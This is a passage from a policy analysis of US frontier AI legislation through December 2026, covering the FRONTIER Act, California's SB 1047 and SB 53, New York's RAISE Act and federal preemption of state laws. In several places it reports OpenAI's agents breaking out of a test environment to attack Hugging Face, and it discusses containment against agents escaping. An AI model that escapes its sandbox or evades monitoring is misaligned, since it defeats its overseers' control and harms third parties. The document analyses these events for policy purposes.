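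American AI laws have left developers to make most such assumptions themselves. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would be more independent than Boeing's authorised employees because they would come from outside the company, though a developer could still pay and replace them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation in 2020 but gave the FAA more control over who does the work and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. A comparable rule for AI would let auditors handle routine checks and have government specialists examine anything new, such as a model that can attack well-defended networks.

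### What carries over to AI

Nuclear rules work partly because inspectors can measure the dangerous material. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and they can compare a plant's records with its stock to see whether any is missing. This check would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them, leave the original in place, and easily make more copies. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that such a theft could seriously weaken any government response, so they want weights secured before developers build sufficiently dangerous systems. The specialised chips used for training are easier to count, but controlling them does little about a model that already exists.

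Frontier models also differ from power reactors in purpose. A reactor makes heat and electricity, so a regulator can list what it must never do. A frontier model's skill at finding flaws in hospital software can be welcome or harmful, depending on whether the hospital asked for it. This is a strong argument for checking customers and monitoring how they use a model, as DNA suppliers do, instead of relying only on an assessment of the model itself.

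Incident reporting carries over best to AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict a catastrophe. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise honest mistakes that they report promptly. Specialists sort the reports so that serious ones aren't lost among trivial ones, and investigators can then find a pattern before anyone dies. California's law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so it doesn't cover near misses of that kind.

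Inspection should also work for AI, though less well. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the NRC's resident inspectors, and giving them privileged access to security information. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring alert. But the inspector might have agreed with the staff, because the rules for judging an agent's logs are far less established than those for judging a reactor control room. Developers reasonably worry about their secrets, and inspectors who spend years in one company may grow too sympathetic to it, which is why the NRC moves its resident inspectors between sites.

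Controlling physical bottlenecks works for biological risks but barely works for cyberattacks. Of the approaches used for other catastrophic risks, numerical safety goals are the hardest to apply to AI. A legislature could write a limit of "no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years" into an AI law, but nobody could show whether a model met it.

Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that the government licensed reactors for two decades before Rasmussen published his study, without a long accident record or a trustworthy estimate of the risk. Regulators compensated by assuming that a serious accident would happen and requiring a strong building around the reactor to contain it. The building at Three Mile Island held in most of the radioactive material, although the designers had not foreseen that particular accident.

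Opponents can reply that nuclear regulators were dealing with a few dozen similar reactors that took years to build, and that their caution may have kept a useful technology expensive. This is a serious objection to a long licensing process for AI, but a much weaker one to containment. A rule could require developers to assume that an agent will try to leave its test environment, and to keep that environment off the internet unless the test requires a connection. Regulators would not have to estimate how likely an escape is, and compliance would cost far less than building a concrete dome over a reactor.

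## How does a policy framework become a law?

In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors. He also wanted a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No markup took place that month, although the bill had sponsors from both parties and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

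Most federal proposals on catastrophic AI risk have stalled around this point or earlier. California and New York passed laws, but only after cutting much from the bills.

### Romney's bill ran out of time

Senator Romney and his colleagues published their framework on 16 April 2024, took comments until 17 May and introduced S. 5616 on 19 December. The bill kept the framework's narrow subject and its threshold of 10^26 operations but loosened the controls.

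| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Overseer | Four options | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| Before training | The developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
| Before release | The developer needs a licence | The developer tests the model and reports; an official may prohibit release |
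| Chip sellers and cloud companies | Vet customers, particularly foreign ones | Vet foreign customers only |

The largest change was that developers would no longer need permission to release a model. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) describes this "presumption of approval" as a way to prevent unnecessary roadblocks. The bill's title reflects the same shift, since the senators had called their framework a plan to mitigate extreme risks but named the bill after American dominance. Between the framework and the bill, Donald Trump had won the presidency and Republicans had won the Senate, so a bill that looked like a licensing scheme had poor prospects.

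The bill also had almost no time to pass. The senators introduced it 15 days before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. The bill got no hearing or vote.

Even with a quick vote, officials might not have had an evaluation ready until December 2025, because the U.S. Senate text gave them a year after enactment to design it. King's office had described the models the bill would cover as "still yet to be developed", but in February 2025 xAI released the first model estimated to be over the threshold.

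The FRONTIER Act does share one feature with S. 5616, which would have put an under secretary of commerce for AI safety in charge. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Its sponsors may have arrived at this independently, since the Commerce Department already tests models.

### California tries twice

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general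 could have sued developers that broke these rules.

Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and Wiener accepted many of them in August. The bill had required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm, and he replaced this with "reasonable care", a more familiar and less demanding standard. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and kept only a small board. False statements to the state could no longer be prosecuted as perjury. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another company's model would be exempt.

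The amendments won over some critics. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

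The first objection is an argument for covering more models, and the second for covering fewer uses. A law could satisfy both by applying to whichever models had dangerous abilities. But SB 53, which Newsom later signed, has the same 10^26 threshold, and its revenue tier ties the main duties even more closely to a company's size. His stated reasons therefore explain only part of the veto. The two bills differ most in how much they require developers to do, which suggests that this mattered more to him than which models the law covered.

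When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would consult a group of experts led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and more outside evaluation. It did not endorse a particular bill.

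Wiener had begun again in January 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. In July, after the experts had reported, he added requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits. He dropped the audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

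| Duty in SB 1047 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Kept, for large developers |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped |
| Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Protect the model from theft | Reduced to describing the protections in the plan and following it |
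| Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped; the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept, with 15 days for most incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers, including contractors | Kept for some employees only |
| Make operators of large computing clusters vet customers | Dropped |
| Pay up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, and 30% for later ones | Reduced to $1 million per violation |

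Most of the duties that survived in SB 53 resemble promises the leading companies had already made. The duties that were dropped would have let an auditor, a court or the attorney general decide that a company's own precautions were not good enough. The expert report also helped SB 53 politically, because Newsom could sign a bill that followed advice he had asked for. But Wiener gave up the audits, even though the experts had wanted more outside evaluation.

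New York's RAISE Act was cut back in two stages. First, the sponsors removed outside audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The version that passed still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, so it might well have applied to Dogwood, the hypothetical company whose model no American law covers.

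New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in its next session. Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025, and the final text in March 2026 omitted the ban on releases and the clause on distillation. However, one change broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, because New York had adopted California's definition.

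Companies increasingly help write these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to the reporter Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), so she expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on them. Their involvement makes a law easier to pass, and their engineers know things about these systems that legislators don't. But it also means that Congress might copy state laws that the largest developers have already found tolerable.

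### The House divides a 269-page draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the US Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title dealt with frontier AI, and others covered subjects such as research funding, school curricula, teacher training and help for workers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would also have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, a renewal that had been held up for other reasons.

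The safety rules in the discussion draft before Congress started from California's definition of catastrophic risk and added licensed auditors, who would inspect large developers every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these rules and a freeze on state laws about how companies develop models would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

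The freeze drew most of the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Ted Lieu helps to lead, declined to support the draft. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) quotes the commission as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

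The draft's length caused a separate problem. The Speaker of the House refers each bill to every committee responsible for one of its subjects, and a committee's chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it. Saxena reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it into 11. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, although it is unclear whether its share included all 11 bills or only some. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a full House vote in December.

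The drawback of dividing the draft was that teacher training and research grants could advance without the rules on catastrophic risk. Those rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Although this bill was smaller than the original draft, the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The sponsors had used the seven weeks since June to revise the rules. They shortened the deadline for incident reports, lowered the revenue threshold, and limited the licensed auditors to the very largest developers. The draft had put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of oversight, but the revised bill gives the rule-making and licensing powers to the new under secretary, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In a statement released by Trahan's office, one supporter, Daniel Parshall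 of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, praised the speed of the work and the bill's "new teeth."

Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, used the announcement to argue that an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the attack can't explain much of the bill's text, because the printed bill from the U.S. House of Representatives is dated 22 July, one day after the disclosure, and most of the drafting must have come earlier.

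The incident brought the bill more attention and prompted Subramanyam to request rules on containment. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. None of this changed the committees' schedules. Obernolte, who belongs to the majority party and leads its policy committee, could say only that he hoped for a hearing in November. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

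That hearing does not seem to have taken place. Neither Lau and colleagues' review of November's events in Congress nor Broadband Breakfast's 26 November account of the bill mentions one. The next hearing on frontier AI is in a different committee. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a subcommittee session on 10 December about encryption and readiness for a major incident, but lists no bill for discussion.

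### The election and Trahan's rewrite

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, with a few races undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined AI with data centres, and many of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but these have little to do with biological weapons or rogue agents. An AP-NORC poll in September is better evidence of opinion on AI itself. In that poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

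The election changed what Trahan could ask for. In July, a Democrat needed Republican support to get any hearing in the House. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Kern thinks Democrats may therefore prefer to wait for stronger safeguards rather than accept the concessions they made in this Congress.

The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan outlined on 19 November would leave stricter state laws in place, which removes the main objection from her own party. It would also let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent, as Fathom had wanted. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

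Doing so would make the bill easier to pass in the House, where Democrats will not need Republican votes, but could make it harder to pass in the Senate and harder still for a Republican president to sign. Obernolte's name was one of the few signs that members of Trump's party would accept binding rules. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Trahan will have to find out which of the Republicans still support it.

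### The president's signature

Trump argued against regulation in September. He predicted that strong rules would bankrupt the leading companies, and wrote mid-month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. AP reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and regards the industry as vital to the stock market.

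A bill's supporters usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on it. If Trump then vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks supporters could probably get 60 votes but that an override would be very difficult. If every Democrat supported the bill, ending debate would take four Republican senators, and an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

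The White House can also help stop a state bill, even though it has no power to veto one. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that was much like SB 53. A committee of Utah's House had approved the bill without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the administration helped to stop it. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since four months later he unseated a state senator in a Republican primary with almost 70% of the vote.

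Congress can avoid some vetoes by attaching a provision to a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the yearly defence act. Its 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons became law this way, and members are now trying to add limits on chip exports to China to this year's act. Wiblin thinks AI safety rules could realistically pass this way too. This method suits short provisions with wide support, such as a duty to report incidents, better than a whole licensing system for auditors. It also gives other members less chance to examine the text.

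Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. AP's list of its topics includes protecting children, electricity costs and copyright, but not catastrophic risk. Democrats could probably win Trump's signature by adding some of his priorities to a bill on frontier models, but they would still have to persuade him to accept the part he dislikes.

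### The bills in December 2026

None of the bills below is known to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law by 3 January.

| Bill | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In the Energy and Commerce and Science committees since July; Trahan has outlined a revision but not released its text |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July |
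| Other bills from the June draft | At least some approved by the Science Committee in July |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Introduced in April by Lieu and Obernolte; no markup |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | In the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025; no markup |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced in September 2025; its sponsors were asking for a vote a year later |
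| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers in September 2026 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the few weeks that remain. His chances look poor, because his party is still in the minority and the bill has not left its committee. He will be better placed in January, because House Democrats chose him in November for the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

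A sponsor can easily reintroduce a bill by filing the same text on the first day of a new Congress, but the committees then have to start over. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly after an incident. The caucus can build support for legislation but has no power to approve it.

A single committee on AI would reduce the problem that made Obernolte and Trahan divide their draft. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled one out. Since then, some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view.

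Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a new framework, the National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Testers would examine high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Her proposal is at the same stage as Romney's was in April 2024, but she has a full two-year Congress ahead of her.

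San Francisco elected Scott Wiener to the House in November. His platform includes federal safety standards with outside verification, which he had to leave out of SB 53.

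## Should a federal law override state laws?

Any federal law on frontier AI would apply to companies that California, New York and Illinois already regulate, so Congress has to decide what happens to the state laws. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which kinds of state law the statute overrides. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would expressly override new state rules on reporting AI safety incidents. States also preempt local rules this way. California's SB 53, for example, bars local governments from adopting rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

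A federal law can override a state law even without a clause that says so. Under conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state law if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Suppose the commerce secretary ordered a developer to suspend a dangerous model, while a state law required the developer to keep it running for hospitals. A court would set aside the state law because the developer could not obey both.

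Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, that rule would override California's 15-day deadline, but another state could still require a report within 24 hours.

The wording of an express preemption clause matters a great deal. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override state law unless it made this clear, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court stopped applying this presumption to these clauses in 2016.

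### Attempts to stop state laws

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A version passed the House as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November President Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed.

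Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as saying that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot void a statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. Congress has passed no frontier AI law that SB 53 could conflict with.

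On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a federal law that would override some state AI laws. Its legislative framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. It would therefore remove the states' rules on catastrophic risk without creating a regulator to write new ones.

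On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The policy statement would only set out the agency's view, and a court would have to decide whether a conflict existed.

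No court has yet ruled on these theories. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, which dealt mainly with discrimination, but the state replaced it in May before a judge ruled. In late November, Broadband Breakfast said it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC would produce a ruling before Congress passes a law.

### What Section 9(b) would override

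The three-year freeze in the June 2026 House draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Saxena, Representative Lori Trahan's office said this would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as the state laws on frontier AI.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives then preserves four kinds of state law:

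- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, if they impose no duties on developers about building or releasing models;
- laws protecting minors from AI;
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The first of these would probably protect California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on older, general laws. But the boundary is untested. Just Security points out that "generally applicable" seems to come from constitutional doctrines with other purposes, such as religious freedom, and that courts may interpret it in ways legislators do not expect.

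Another problem is that the word "new" is ambiguous. If it means "later than this act", the clause doesn't override SB 53, which California passed in 2025. If it means "additional to the duties in this act", the clause overrides most of SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which supports the second reading, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' summary.

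The clause also overrides some mild state rules while allowing some strict ones. A state could not make a developer publish its safety plan. But a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the ban Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, does not obviously concern disclosure, audits or incident reports, the three areas the clause covers. Whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside those areas. A developer could still argue that a state ban conflicts with the rest of the act, and might win.

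The part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they involve a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. Read literally, it could stop a state from making the developer of a diagnostic program report errors that injured patients. The advocacy group ARI warned that drafting flaws might extend the override to laws protecting patients and consumers. This breadth would also help Dogwood, the invented company whose distilled model falls below the compute threshold. No state could require Dogwood to report an escape, and the federal act would not require a report either.

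ARI also objected to the timing, because the override would begin at once while the market for auditors took years to develop. Assuming the clause covers existing laws, the states' reporting rules would lapse the day the act became law. If that day were 1 July 2027, the under secretary in charge would have until 28 December to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers until July 2028 to publish safety plans. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one starts.

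States would keep a role in enforcement. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, with a single standard and several enforcers, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Under the July bill, state attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue over violations. But a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could sue first and settle cheaply.

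### Two invented rules under both versions

Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace Section 9(b) with a floor, keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal act in force. Suppose a state passes two rules after Congress enacts the federal act. The first requires developers to report every critical safety incident within 24 hours, instead of the federal 72 hours. The second requires them to publish their safety reports in full, although the federal act lets them redact trade secrets and security details.

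| Invented state rule | Section 9(b), July 2026 | Floor, November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Report every incident within 24 hours | Void, because it adds a duty on incident reports | Stands, because it is stricter and a developer can meet both deadlines |
| Publish safety reports without redactions | Void, because it adds a duty on disclosure | Probably void, at least for security details |

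If Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, discovered at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an agent had escaped, Section 9(b) would give it until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the federal government. The floor would also require it to tell the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That is inconvenient, but Larkspur could meet both deadlines by sending the same report to both offices on Monday night.

The rule against redactions is harder to classify. The state could call it more protective because it gives the public more information, but attackers could read the security details too. A court would probably settle the matter under ordinary conflict preemption. If a report contained classified information, Larkspur could not obey both the state rule and federal secrecy law. If it contained a trade secret, Larkspur could obey both state and federal law, because the federal act permits redactions without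 requiring them. The court would then ask whether Congress meant to guarantee developers that choice. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving state-law claims.

Trahan has not yet released the text, so it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective, or whether they would compare whole laws or single provisions. To compare whole laws, a judge would have to weigh California's slow deadline against its protection of whistleblowers. Comparing provisions would be more predictable, because federal law would override the deadline but leave the whistleblower rules in place.

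### Utah's HB 286

HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House helped to stop, came from Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google. It would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would also have needed a plan to protect children if minors were likely to use the chatbots. Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

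The White House called the bill "unfixable" in its letter to Utah's Senate leader on 12 February 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

The complaint about a patchwork of rules does little to explain such firm opposition. Apart from the child-protection plan, HB 286 added little to what California already required of large developers. The word "unfixable" suggests that the administration objected to any state regulation of how companies develop AI, a position it took five weeks later in its March framework.

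If Utah passed the same bill after the FRONTIER Act became law, Section 9(b) would void the bill's requirements for a safety plan and incident reports. The requirement for a child-protection plan and whistleblowers' right to sue would probably remain in force. Under the floor approach, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace Utah's 15-day deadline. It is harder to predict whether the safety plan requirement would stand, because it would largely duplicate the federal one and so be neither stronger nor weaker.

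### One rulebook or several

The best argument for a federal law is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. A company in California could release a model that helps an attacker in Texas shut down hospitals in Ohio, and Ohio's legislature has little control over the company or the attacker. Fiefia told a conference on 1 December that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. But this argument also supports a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. Developers usually write one safety plan for the whole country, so a stricter rule in New York would also give people in Ohio some protection.

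Uniform rules would also be cheaper to follow. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told the same conference that states could define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules burden small companies most. His example of a real contradiction came from online safety rather than AI: some laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep. But the three frontier laws are nearly identical and place their heaviest duties on large companies. Even if all 50 states passed their own versions and each cost a developer another $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year, a small share of the cost of training one leading model.

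CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the benefits of preemption much higher. In November 2025 he estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore assumes that state laws substantially slow adoption, that preemption would remove the delay, and that wider use of AI would raise productivity.

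Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the total saving would fall to about $320 billion. At a tenth of his assumed effect, it would be about $95 billion. These estimates assume that revenue rises in proportion to adoption. The saving depends heavily on how much state laws slow adoption, which nobody has measured independently.

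The estimate is also a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act, because it concerns state AI laws in general. According to the same analysis, there were 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only a few of those dealt with catastrophic risk. A rule that requires OpenAI to report the theft of its model weights is unlikely to discourage a dentist from buying scheduling software.

Those who want to keep state laws point out that the states acted while Congress did not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Congress has used their results, since the FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California. He also objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit was in the June draft, and the July bill's override has no end date. Fiefia's point about speed is sound,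 as the rapid growth in models' hacking ability shows. A state legislature that could not respond for three years would have to rely on Congress to notice the change and act.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its preemption of state laws. The July bill addressed part of that criticism by narrowing the override, and the floor would address most of the rest.

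A single national rule is most valuable for decisions to stop a model and least valuable for reports. If officials in 50 states could each prohibit a release, the most cautious one could keep a model off much of the market, and a developer might face contradictory orders. Sending reports to several offices, however, takes a company little effort. Section 9(b) partly reverses these priorities, because it clearly overrides state reporting rules but may leave room for state bans. A better clause would reserve emergency orders and licences for the federal government and let states ask for more information. States could reduce the paperwork by accepting the federal form, as New York's law already allows for incident reports.

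Companies may still resist a floor, because the promise of one national rulebook helped make audits and emergency orders acceptable to them. But their bargaining position has weakened since the November election. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* calls preemption by Congress "far less likely" because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a floor. If Congress passes nothing, companies will keep following the state laws, and Fiefia and other state legislators can add to them.
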